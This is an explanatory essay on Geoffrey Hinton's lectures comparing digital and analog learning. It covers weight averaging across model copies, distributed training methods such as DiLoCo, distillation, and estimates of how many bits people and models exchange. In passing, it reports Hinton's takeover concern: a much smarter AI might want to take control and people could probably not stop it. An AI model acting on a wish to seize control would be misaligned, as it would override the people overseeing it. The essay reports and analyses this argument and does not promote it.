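# Hinton's "Two Paths to Intelligence" lectures: how digital copies share what they learn, and what he concludes from it

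## Digital and analog computation: where the argument starts

"Two Paths to Intelligence" is a public lecture that Geoffrey Hinton gave in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. In it, and in related talks before and after, he compared two kinds of machine that learn. A digital computer can run the same learned program on any number of chips, whereas what an analog device such as a brain learns works only on the hardware that learned it. As late as December 2022, Hinton presented brain-like analog devices as the future. By May 2023, he argued that digital systems are probably far better at acquiring knowledge, that they may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that they could end up in control.

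Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has worked on neural networks since 1972. He received the Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He left Google at the end of April 2023, after ten years there. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) in an interview that he left because he was old, but he used his departure to warn about the dangers of AI.

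### Weights, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers another's. Training changes the weights, so together they hold what the network has learned.

At the EmTech Digital conference in early May 2023, Hinton explained training using the example of a network that detects whether a picture shows a bird (transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*). A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers. A unit can detect an edge if it has large positive weights to one column of pixels and large negative weights to the column beside it. The contributions cancel when both columns are equally bright, and the unit becomes active when only the first is bright. Units in the next layer can combine edges into something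 like a beak or an eye, and a further layer can respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions. Setting all those weights by hand would be close to impossible, so training starts with random weights. The network might then give a picture of a bird a 0.5 probability of being a bird, and training alters every weight slightly to raise that probability to 0.501.

The gradient is the list that guides those alterations. It has one number for each weight: how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

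new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry

One way to find the gradient is to raise one weight slightly, run the network again to see how the error changes, and repeat this for every other weight. Hinton said the large language models of 2023 had about a trillion connections, so this method would need about a trillion runs for a single update to the weights. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

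A network with two weights is enough to show how. Its input is x = 1, its middle unit is h = w₁x, and its output is y = w₂h. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the output is 0.5. If the output should be 1 and the error is half the squared difference, the error is 0.125.

- At the output, the error changes at a rate of y − 1 = −0.5 as y rises.
- The entry for w₂ is that rate times h, or −0.25.
- Passing the rate back through the second connection means multiplying it by w₂, which gives −0.5 at the middle unit.
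- The entry for w₁ is this figure times x, or −0.5.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.55 and 1.025, the output rises to about 0.56, and the error falls to about 0.095. As the third line shows, the procedure needs the true strength of a connection to send the error back through it. A digital computer stores that strength in memory, but on analog hardware it may be unknown.

### The digital path

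A learned program can move from one digital machine to another because of a fixed boundary between software and hardware. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, describes it through the instruction set architecture, the specification of every operation that a processor can carry out. Programs are combinations of those operations. Chips may differ in size, speed and design, but each has to implement the operations on the list, so the same weights give the same results on all of them. (Small rounding differences do occur in practice when chips add numbers in a different order.)

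For this reliability, manufacturers have to build the circuits precisely, and the circuits have to run at enough power that stray variation never turns a 0 into a 1. Most digital designs also keep the weights in one place and do the arithmetic in another. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that moving data between a processor and off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. It also reports that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, used 1,287 megawatt hours. That much energy would run brain-like hardware for about 4,900 years at thirty watts, Hinton's round figure. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because one training run serves every copy of the model, while the energy a brain uses educates only one person.

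At EmTech Digital, Hinton said that digital intelligence needs too much energy and too much careful fabrication to have evolved directly, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it.

### The analog path and mortal computation

Hinton had known of this contrast since he was a student at Cambridge, when the philosopher Bernard Williams told him that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. Joshua Rothman tells the story in a November 2023 *New Yorker* profile, which Nieman Storyboard republished with annotations. Rothman also reports that Hinton spent his last few years at Google trying to build special chips that resembled the brain in this respect.

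In this kind of analog chip, the weight of a connection is its conductance, or how easily it lets current through. Current equals voltage times conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. The circuit therefore computes a weighted sum, the operation neural networks perform most, without fetching any numbers from memory. "You would go from using a megawatt to thirty watts," Hinton told Rothman, which is a reduction of more than 30,000-fold. He was describing his hope for the approach, not a measurement from a working chip.

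Analog components vary, however. Engineers could reduce the variation with tighter manufacturing, but that would bring back much of the cost. Hinton's idea was to let the learning exploit it. If the two-weight network runs on a chip whose first connection passes 20% more current than its setting calls for, learning will arrive at settings whose product is about 0.83, because 1.2 × 0.83 gives the right output of 1. Nobody needs to know about the 20%. But on a chip whose first connection passes 20% too little current, the same settings give an output of 0.67. In a network with many layers, such mismatches would compound and make the copied weights useless.

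Hinton calls this mortal computation. Kleiner quotes the 2022 paper in which Hinton coined the term: the learned values serve only one instance of the hardware, so "the computation they perform is mortal: it dies with the hardware." Knowledge in a digital model is immortal, but only if, as Hinton explained at EmTech Digital, someone has stored the weights and another machine can run the same instructions. A device is mortal because it uses the quirks of its own hardware, so an analog chip that held its conductances to known values could take weights from another chip well enough.

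Kleiner, who studies whether consciousness could be a mortal computation, sees two ways to read the 2022 paper. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer knows in full, or one that breaks some of the limits of Turing's mathematical model of a computer. Hinton's argument needs only the first reading. On that reading, anyone who could measure a device accurately enough could simulate it digitally and preserve what it had learned, so mortality is a practical limit rather than a law of nature. Measuring a brain with a hundred trillion connections that accurately is far out of reach, which is enough for Hinton's purposes.

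Learning is the harder engineering problem. Suppose the second connection of the chip in the example were also off by 20%. Backpropagation would send the error back using that connection's nominal strength instead of its true strength, so the gradient entry for the first weight would be wrong. In a network with many layers, these errors would build up. Mortal hardware therefore needs a learning procedure that works without a good model of the hardware. Nudging one weight at a time meets this requirement but is far too slow for a large network, and Hinton concedes that no procedure yet found for analog hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation.

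### From drawback to advantage

At the end of 2022, Hinton still predicted that future computers would be "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the nervous system, and "mortal", according to a ZDNET article quoted in Benzon (2022). He knew that such machines could not copy what they had learned. "They would have to go to school," he later told Rothman. But he thought the energy saving was worth it.

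A few months later Hinton had reversed his view. "Over the last few months I've changed my mind completely," he said at EmTech Digital, and he gave the performance of systems like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as one reason. Separating software from hardware takes more power, but it lets a digital model run as many copies that can pool what they learn. Hinton had previously thought that a mortal machine's low power use made up for its inability to be copied. He now thought this inability would make it lose to digital machines.

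Hinton changed his mind between December and May because of evidence that digital networks work far better than he had expected, and because of his view about why they do. The facts about hardware were the same in both months, so they cannot explain the change alone. *Mortal Computation* draws the opposite lesson from the hardware comparison. Ororbia and Friston accept that mortal programs cannot move between machines, but they think the savings in energy and hardware cost outweigh this, and they see mortal computing as a crucial pathway to artificial general intelligence.

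### The talks

Hinton gave the argument at least six times in ten months.

- Early May 2023, EmTech Digital. This was an interview that Hinton gave by video link, in the week the news of his departure from Google came out. Copying, averaging, the immortality of stored weights and the risk of a takeover are all in it already.
- 25 May 2023, Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The official text is a one-paragraph abstract, published beside a recording in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).
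- 10 July 2023, Toronto, a keynote to the Association for Computational Linguistics. The title was the same but the plan was different. Hinton (2023), in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, promised a history of neural language models, some differences between digital and biological intelligence, and a discussion of whether current models have subjective experience.
- 27 October 2023, University of Toronto, under a new title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" Timings from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?* give about eleven minutes to the two ways of computing and about thirty to language models and whether they understand.
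- November 2023, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the new title.
- 19 February 2024, Oxford, the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture of the university, again under the new title.

Hinton's MIT abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, revises the Cambridge one. He had made the changes by October, since the University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) has essentially the same text. He dropped a promise to describe a learning algorithm for analog hardware and added the word "immortal" for digital models. The Cambridge abstract had digital agents looking at different data. The new one has thousands of agents and thousands of datasets, and Hinton uses this to explain how current chatbots, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, learn "thousands of times more" than a single human. This is a stronger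 kind of claim than the one at Cambridge, where he had described something digital computation allows.

He also added an ending about control, in which he argues that digital intelligences should be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. He adds that people could probably not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take over, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that none ever wants to. Given what he had said at EmTech Digital, the abstract had changed more than his opinions. The sentence stating the main conclusion, about acquiring knowledge and becoming more intelligent than people, is the same in both versions.

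The Oxford lecture was close to the later version. The passages that Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, quotes from it match the MIT abstract almost word for word, and the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) contains the same remarks on religion, war and control.

### The argument in steps

The abstracts supply every step below except premise 6. Hinton goes from "far better at acquiring knowledge" to "much more intelligent" within one sentence and gives no separate reason for the move, but the argument does not work without one.

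1. The weights of a digital model work in the same way on any suitable machine, so the model can run as many copies and can outlast its hardware. The price is high energy use and precise fabrication.
2. Hardware that learns by exploiting its own analog quirks could use far less power, but the weights it learns are useless on any other device. Brains are hardware of this sort.
3. Copies of a digital model can learn from different data and share the results very efficiently by averaging their weight changes.
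4. Learners that cannot share weights, people included, have to teach one another, with the pupil imitating what the teacher produces. This is slow.
5. Digital networks can learn by backpropagation, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Together with premises 1 to 4, this makes large-scale digital computation probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation.
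6. A system that is far better at acquiring knowledge than people are will, before long, be much more intelligent than they are.
7. If a much more intelligent system ever wanted to take control, people could probably not stop it.

Hinton concludes that digital intelligence may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that it may replace them unless they can ensure that it never wants to take control.

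## How identical copies pool what they learn

Premise 3 is that copies of a digital model can learn from different data and share the results by averaging. The arithmetic is simple, and AI companies do this every day. How much the premise supports the rest of the argument depends on how many copies take part, how long they go between exchanges, and whether they are in training or in use.

### One round of averaging

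Suppose that N copies of a network start with the same weights, w. One round goes like this:

1. Each copy gets its own batch of examples.
2. Copy i runs backpropagation on its batch and obtains a gradient, gᵢ.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and compute the average.
4. Every copy takes the same small step against that average.

In symbols, with η for the step size and Σ for the sum over all copies:

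w ← w − η · (1/N) · Σ gᵢ

The copies began with the same weights and made the same change, so they are still identical and can start another round right away.

This is the same as one ordinary training step on all the data together. If each batch has m examples, each gᵢ is the average of m single-example gradients, so the average of the N gradients is the average over all N × m examples. (If the batches differ in size, each gradient is weighted by the size of its batch.) One machine with all the examples would compute the same average and take the same step, so using copies saves time but does not change what the model learns.

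Hinton's favourite illustration is 10,000 copies, each trained on a different part of the data. In his EmTech Digital interview (Coconote transcript), he said that "whenever one of them learns anything all the others know it", because they all change their weights by the average of their gradient steps. In a later podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he called the procedure "very democratic".

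Hinton's descriptions differ on what the copies average. In the Cambridge abstract, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they average their weight changes. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, they average the weights themselves. If the copies start with the same weights, both methods give the same result, because the average of the new weights is the old weights plus the average change. Averaging gradients also gives this result, but only if the copies share them after every step and use the plain update rule above.

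### Two copies, two lessons

For example, a network might have two inputs and the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate η is 0.5, and the loss is ½(y − t)² for a target t. The gradient for each weight is (y − t) times that weight's input.

Copy A trains on x = (1, 0) with target 2, and its gradient is (−2, 0). Copy B trains on x = (0, 1) with target 4, and its gradient is (0, −4). The average gradient is (−1, −2), so both copies move their weights to (0.5, 1). Copy A's second weight is now a quarter of the way to 4, the value that fits B's example, although A never trained on that example. Each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and after ten rounds both copies are at about (1.89, 3.77), which is 94% of the way to (2, 4).

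So the other copies don't fully learn something as soon as one copy does. Alone, copy A would have closed half of its gap in one step, but averaging cut that to a quarter because B's gradient was zero for that weight. If only one copy in 10,000 encountered a certain fact, the average would contain a ten-thousandth of that copy's change. In the example, a larger step (η = 2) can make up for this and bring both copies to (2, 4) in a single round, but only because the two lessons use different weights.

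Now suppose both copies receive the input x = (1, 0), but A's target is 2 and B's is 4. The average gradient for w₁ is w₁ − 3, so with η = 0.5 w₁ converges to 3 in both copies, which fits neither example. With η = 2, starting from 0, it would alternate between 0 and 6 forever. A single network trained on both examples would behave the same way, so the problem comes from the data rather than the averaging. If the inputs distinguished the two cases, say with x₂ = 1 for B, the weights (2, 2) would fit both. But identical copies cannot keep giving different answers to the same question, as two people with different experiences can.

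### Many agents or one training run

The standard name for this procedure is data-parallel training. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes it as splitting a batch across devices, then combining and applying the gradients. It remains the default way to train large language models, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025).

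In his later abstracts, Hinton attributes the breadth of GPT-4 and Gemini to thousands of agents. In data-parallel training, these agents are the parallel workers of a single training run, which ends with one set of weights. The workers have identical weights before every step, so they have no separate histories beyond the slice of the current batch that each one processes.

Hinton is still right that parallel copies matter for breadth, because without them nobody could train a model on so much text in a reasonable time. But the word "agents" suggests individuals that become experts in different things and then merge. Copies would have to train separately for a long time to do that, which is a harder problem.

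### Why extra copies cannot replace successive steps

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. If N copies use independent batches, averaging their gradients divides the variance by N and the typical error by √N. A hundred copies cut the error to a tenth, and 10,000 cut it to a hundredth.

At some point a more accurate gradient stops being useful. It gives the best direction from the current weights only, and after the step the copies need a new one, which they could not have computed in advance. McCandlish and his co-authors derived a formula for this under simplifying assumptions:

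progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale is roughly the batch size at which the noise in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Suppose one copy's batch is a hundredth of the noise scale. One copy then makes about 1% of the maximum progress per step, 100 copies make 50%, and 10,000 copies make 99%. Going from one copy to 100 speeds up learning about fiftyfold, but adding another 9,900 only doubles the speed. The batch size at which returns fall off like this is the critical batch size.

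In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved versions of two language models with a range of batch sizes, and found that the 2018 noise estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). So there is room for many more copies than the 2018 method implied, though not at the very beginning of training.

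In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the limit depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula: the critical batch size in tokens is 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens. For a trillion training tokens, that is about 10 million tokens per batch, so training takes about 100,000 steps, one after another. Ten thousand copies would each process about 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, between exchanges. With a hundred times as much data, the useful batch would be only about nine times as large.

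The formula was fitted to far less data than a trillion tokens, and the batch-size limit also seems to vary with the training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost the same loss for batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens when training on 10.4 billion tokens. For that amount of data, the formula would put the limit at about 1.2 million. The comparison is loose because the two works define the limit differently.

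Arthur Douillard and colleagues tested this more directly in *DiLoCo* (2023). They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their baseline model reached 16.23. Training on eight times as much data lowered this to 15.30 when they made the batches eight times as large, and to 14.72 when they instead ran eight times as many successive steps. The parallel version got about three-fifths of the improvement in an eighth of the time. That makes it an excellent choice when time is short, but eight copies learning together still improved less than one copy learning for eight times as long.

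### Copies that train apart

Exchanging gradients after every step requires very fast connections, and one slow machine holds up all the others. Instead, each copy can take many steps alone before the copies average their weights. This works even better in the two-lesson example. If each copy trains alone until it finishes its lesson, A reaches (2, 0) and B reaches (0, 4). Their average is (1, 2), so one exchange gives both copies half of each lesson instead of a quarter.

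Averaging can fail because the weights in a deep network work in combination. The small network in the previous section multiplied its two weights, so to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1 it needs w₁ × w₂ = 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both do this, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56. If the copies had stayed close together, at (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.91), their average would have been off by only about 0.3%.

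In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples, and then averaged the weights of each pair. The averaged network was very bad when the two had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Their method, federated averaging, relies on this result. It sends the same weights to every device, lets each device train for a while, averages the resulting weights and repeats. This needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than averaging after every step.

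DiLoCo applies the same idea to language models. Each copy trains alone, then a second optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into weight changes) treats the average weight change as if it were a gradient and adds momentum from earlier rounds. In the 2023 experiment, eight copies that exchanged only every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the large-batch run, with 500 times less communication. By default, the copies started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps, so they already had a lot in common.

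The disadvantage of training copies separately shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues found that eight copies exchanging updates every 30 steps ended with a loss 3.9% higher than data-parallel training at 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two copies did slightly better than data-parallel training at 2.4 billion. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) also let copies run at different speeds and continue when one fails. Eight such copies matched data-parallel training on text and image tests with up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

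Performance gets worse as the number of copies grows. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of data among up to 96 copies of a 512-million-weight model, which pooled what they had learned every 30 steps. With AdamW, a very common optimizer, the loss for 96 copies was 12% higher than with data-parallel training, which means the perplexity was more than a third higher. With the most robust optimizer in the study, the loss was 2.1% higher.

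Drift may not be the main cause. In a smaller model with 64 copies, the AdamW penalty was already almost 10% when the copies averaged after every step and had no time to drift. AdamW rescales each gradient entry by its recent typical size, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling the average. On the first step, the rescaling leaves little more than the sign of each entry. If three copies have gradients of 1, 1 and −5 for some weight, the average gradient is −1, so the weight should go up. But two of the three signs are positive, so averaging the rescaled steps moves it down.

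In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between giving each copy a larger batch, which makes its own gradient less noisy, and adding copies, which does not. The two changes therefore call for different step sizes. With better settings carried over from a small model, an 823-million-weight model had 8.1% lower loss than with a published recipe for DiLoCo. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the penalty in other studies.

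The time between exchanges has a less consistent effect. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two copies had a perplexity (lower is better) of 34.13 with an exchange at every step, 35.35 with one every 128 steps and 36.37 with one every 512. But with four copies, exchanging every 128 steps gave the best result of all.

The most worrying result comes from Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They trained eight copies of a 550-million-weight model that exchanged updates every 100 steps, then trained the merged model further for conversation. It scored 0.016 on a combined measure of chat tasks, while the data-parallel version scored 0.119. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages did not help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the copies' internal representations had drifted apart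 in a way later training could not repair.

I would not put much weight on that explanation yet, because something in the set-up may have worked badly. Their loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data-parallel training, whereas Charles and colleagues found a gap of about 0.045 for eight copies of a model of the same size. Those copies did exchange more frequently, however. The result shows that a merged model can look acceptable in its first stage of training and still do badly later.

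The evidence supports pooling among copies that train separately for tens or hundreds of steps on the same general kind of text. It does not cover copies that spend months in different occupations and then average what they know, and it involves 96 copies rather than 10,000.

### Copies in public use

Chatbots usually don't learn from conversations in the way Hinton describes, or share what users tell them with every other copy. Most copies in public use run with fixed weights and compute no gradients. A chatbot can use what someone told it a minute ago because the earlier text is part of its input, and some products save notes for later conversations, but neither process changes the weights.

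A company can still use what happens in use to update every copy, though more slowly, by collecting records, training on them centrally and replacing the old weights with new ones. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it frequently retrains Tab, its model that suggests edits as programmers type, on which suggestions people accept or reject. This comes closest to Hinton's picture, although the copies produce data for one training process and do not teach one another. That is no disadvantage, because a training step on the pooled data is the same as a step on the averaged gradients.

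McMahan and colleagues proposed a scheme closer to the literal picture, in which each phone would train its copy of the model on its owner's photos and typing and send back only weight updates, so the private data never left the phone. They expected each phone to take part in only a few rounds a day. Nine years later, Acker and colleagues still listed training on users' devices among the promises of methods like DiLoCo.

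Constant learning from use can also make a network lose what it learned earlier, as the two-input network shows. Suppose it has learned the weights (2, 2), which give 2 for the input (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). The right answer for (1, 1) then changes to 6, and the network trains on that example alone. Both weights rise equally, to (3, 3), so the network now gives 3 for (1, 0), where the right answer is still 2. The weights (2, 4) would have fitted both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and work on how to keep learning without it is called continual learning. A common remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which is easier in a central training run than in thousands of separate copies.

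Hinton described this kind of learning as still to come. At EmTech Digital he said that digital intelligence had so far absorbed what people wrote "in a fairly slow way", and that it could learn much faster once it began to experience the world directly.

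## Teaching without shared weights: distillation and the limits of language

Copies can average their weight changes only because their weights are the same or nearly the same. Other learners have to teach one another, and premise 4 of Hinton's argument is that this is slow. In recent talks he has estimated that a sentence holds about 100 bits, while copies of a large model exchange about a trillion. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The first figure agrees with measurements of speech, but the second counts the bits the copies send, which is far more than they can learn from them.

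### Learning from a teacher's outputs

The technical version of teaching is distillation, which Hinton helped to develop. A very large network, or a group of networks whose outputs are combined, often gives the best answers but takes too much computation to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large one, the teacher. They treated a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to think of that knowledge as the network's weights, they wrote, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a network of a different shape.

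A network that classifies pictures gives each category a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for category i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a car and gives "car" a score of 10, "truck" 5 and "carrot" 0:

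| Temperature | car | truck | carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| T = 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

An ordinary label would give the student only the word "car". The teacher's probabilities also show that a car resembles a truck more than a carrot, but at T = 1 this barely affects training. The gradient for each of the student's scores is the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by T. If the student starts with a probability of one third for each category, training at T = 1 would at first lower its scores for "truck" and "carrot" almost equally. At T = 5, it would lower the score for "carrot" nearly three times as much as the score for "truck". Student and teacher use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

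Hinton and his co-authors tested this on handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller network trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at T = 20. The small network had no other safeguard against overfitting, which made 146 a weak baseline and may explain part of the gain.

In a more convincing test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after they increased its bias towards answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

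### People as teachers

In his 2023 abstract for MIT, Hinton describes the same process in analog machines, where a younger computer learns by mimicking the outputs of an older one. He calls this "slow and painful". In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that when one person tells another something, the listener's brain tries to work out how to change its connections so that it would have been more likely to produce the same next word. For example, a listener who has heard "fish and" learns little if the next word is "chips" but a lot if it is "cucumber". Hinton called this account "rather simplistic" but roughly right, and added that nobody knows how a brain finds out which connections to strengthen.

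Information theory measures the surprise of a word as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the listener gave it. "Chips" carries about 0.15 bits if the listener gave it a 90% chance, while "cucumber" carries about 13 bits if its chance was one in 10,000.

However, a listener hears only the word the speaker chose, not the probabilities of the alternatives. Learning from speech is therefore closer to training on ordinary labels than to the 2015 distillation method. Language models learned from people under the same restriction, because the target at each point in a text is the single word the writer used. In a lecture in Hobart, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton compared today's models with the early Go programs that imitated expert moves. Language models still acquired more human knowledge than a person does, because many copies read at once.

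Human teachers make up for some of this. They say that something looks like a truck but isn't one, and they correct a pupil's attempts. Digital models can go much further without sharing any weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a form of distillation in some experiments where the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. For the small Pythia models in the study, that means 50,304 numbers at each position where a human teacher would offer one word. The student needed fewer training steps than one that saw only the teacher's chosen tokens. Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Two digital models of different designs cannot average their weights, but if they share most of a vocabulary, they have a much richer way to teach than people do.

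### A hundred bits against a trillion

The Cambridge and MIT abstracts of 2023 contain no bit figures. Hinton's later numbers vary:

- In the abstract of his 2025 lecture at the University of Bristol, digital models are millions of times more efficient at sharing than people.
- In the June 2025 podcast, a sentence holds "maybe 100 bits", people are lucky to manage 10 bits a second, and copies transfer trillions of bits a second, which makes them "billions of times better than us".
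- In the Hobart lecture (summary dated 8 January 2026), two copies share a billion bits against about 100 for a sentence, a factor of ten million.
- In an undated interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted by CEOInterviews, copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits".
- In another talk summarised by Stellar Moments, also undated but recent enough to mention GPT-5, the factor is again in the billions.

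The figure of a trillion bits comes from counting about one bit for each of a trillion weights. This underestimates the traffic, since training systems commonly use 16 bits for each number.

The figure of about 100 bits for a sentence is sound. *Professional or Amateur?*, a work on how the brain holds speech sounds in memory, gives an average of about six syllables a second across spoken languages. Languages with faster syllables convey less information in each one, so speech conveys about 35 to 40 bits a second overall. That is six or seven bits a syllable, or about 100 bits for a sentence of 16 syllables.

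Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second matches a different measurement. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which put the rate for a wide range of human behaviour at around 10 bits a second. Their figure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Estimates for speech may be higher partly because counting syllables ignores how well a listener can predict them from the rest of the conversation.

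Conveying a trillion bits would take about 800 years of nonstop talking at 40 bits a second, and more than 3,000 years at 10 bits a second.

### Bits sent and bits learned

Those centuries are the wrong comparison, because a trillion bits of traffic cannot carry a trillion bits of new information. Suppose copy A computes a gradient from a batch of text and sends it to copy B. B has the same weights and runs the same training program, so A could have sent the text instead, and B could have computed the gradient itself. The gradient therefore contains no information about the world that was not in the text.

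This limits how much the copies can learn from one exchange. If a batch of 4 million tokens is divided among all the copies, and each token carries 2 bits that the model could not predict, the whole batch contains 8 million such bits, or one megabyte. With a trillion weights at 16 bits each, every copy's update is two terabytes, two million times as much. The DiLoCo results are consistent with this, since copies that communicated 500 times less still learned about as well.

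Eight million bits would take 56 hours to say at 40 bits a second, or about nine days at 10, while the copies may exchange them in seconds. If one training step took ten seconds, the copies would gain at most 800,000 bits a second, which is 20,000 times the faster rate of speech. Larger batches would raise this figure, but only so far, because very large batches bring diminishing returns. On these assumptions, Hinton's ratio should be in the tens or hundreds of thousands, and his "billions" describes the raw data sent over the network.

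A training run of a trillion tokens, at 2 bits each, holds 2 trillion bits, or about 1,600 years of speech. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits is about right for everything a large model could learn in training, but much too big for a single exchange.

The copies send so much more than they learn because computing a gradient takes far more work than receiving one. If 10,000 copies sent one another their shares of the text, each would need to process all 10,000. When they send gradients instead, each copy processes only its own share and still benefits from the rest. People can divide up a library too, but each person then has to listen to everyone else's report.

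### How much a model can hold

Measurements of storage give the same order of magnitude. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with random details such as birthdays and employers, so they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. Networks trained on these texts stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times. When irrelevant text outnumbered the useful text seven to one, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, though marking the useful texts with a special token recovered most of the loss.

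In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83. So most of the bits used to store a weight hold nothing that the network has learned. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in tests with random labels.

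These experiments measured three different things, namely facts that a model can use in answering questions, random strings, and arbitrary labels, and none of the figures is a proven maximum. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the first two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. Based on all three, a model with a trillion weights would hold between 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits, built up over all of its training.

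That allows a rough check on Hinton's statement that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would receive about 17 billion bits. A trillion weights at 2 bits each hold about 120 times as much. The ratio reaches the thousands if people keep less than about an eighth of what they take in, which is plausible. But the 10-bit rate is for performing tasks and may leave out much of what people learn by looking and moving.

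Counting bits also doesn't show what makes knowledge useful. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per token, that is about a thousand times more information than the model could store at 3.6 bits per weight. In their experiments, models memorised until they were full, then began to replace particulars with general patterns. A pattern may take few bits to store and still let a model answer questions that no training text contained.

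### What a sentence can draw on

The same point favors humans in the comparison. If a doctor has narrowed the cause of a patient's rash to 32 equally likely diseases and a colleague says "measles", the word supplies 5 bits. The doctor now also knows how the illness will probably develop, how it spreads and whom to warn, because both of them learned this years ago and the word only had to identify the disease. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár makes a related objection to Hinton, that people can learn a general rule from one sentence.

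The same sentence is more useful to a listener who shares the speaker's knowledge, but a listener who lacks that knowledge still has to learn it. A student with no medical training gets little from the word "measles", and filling that gap takes years of further sentences. Language models can also draw on knowledge they share with people and with one another, so this advantage is not unique to people.

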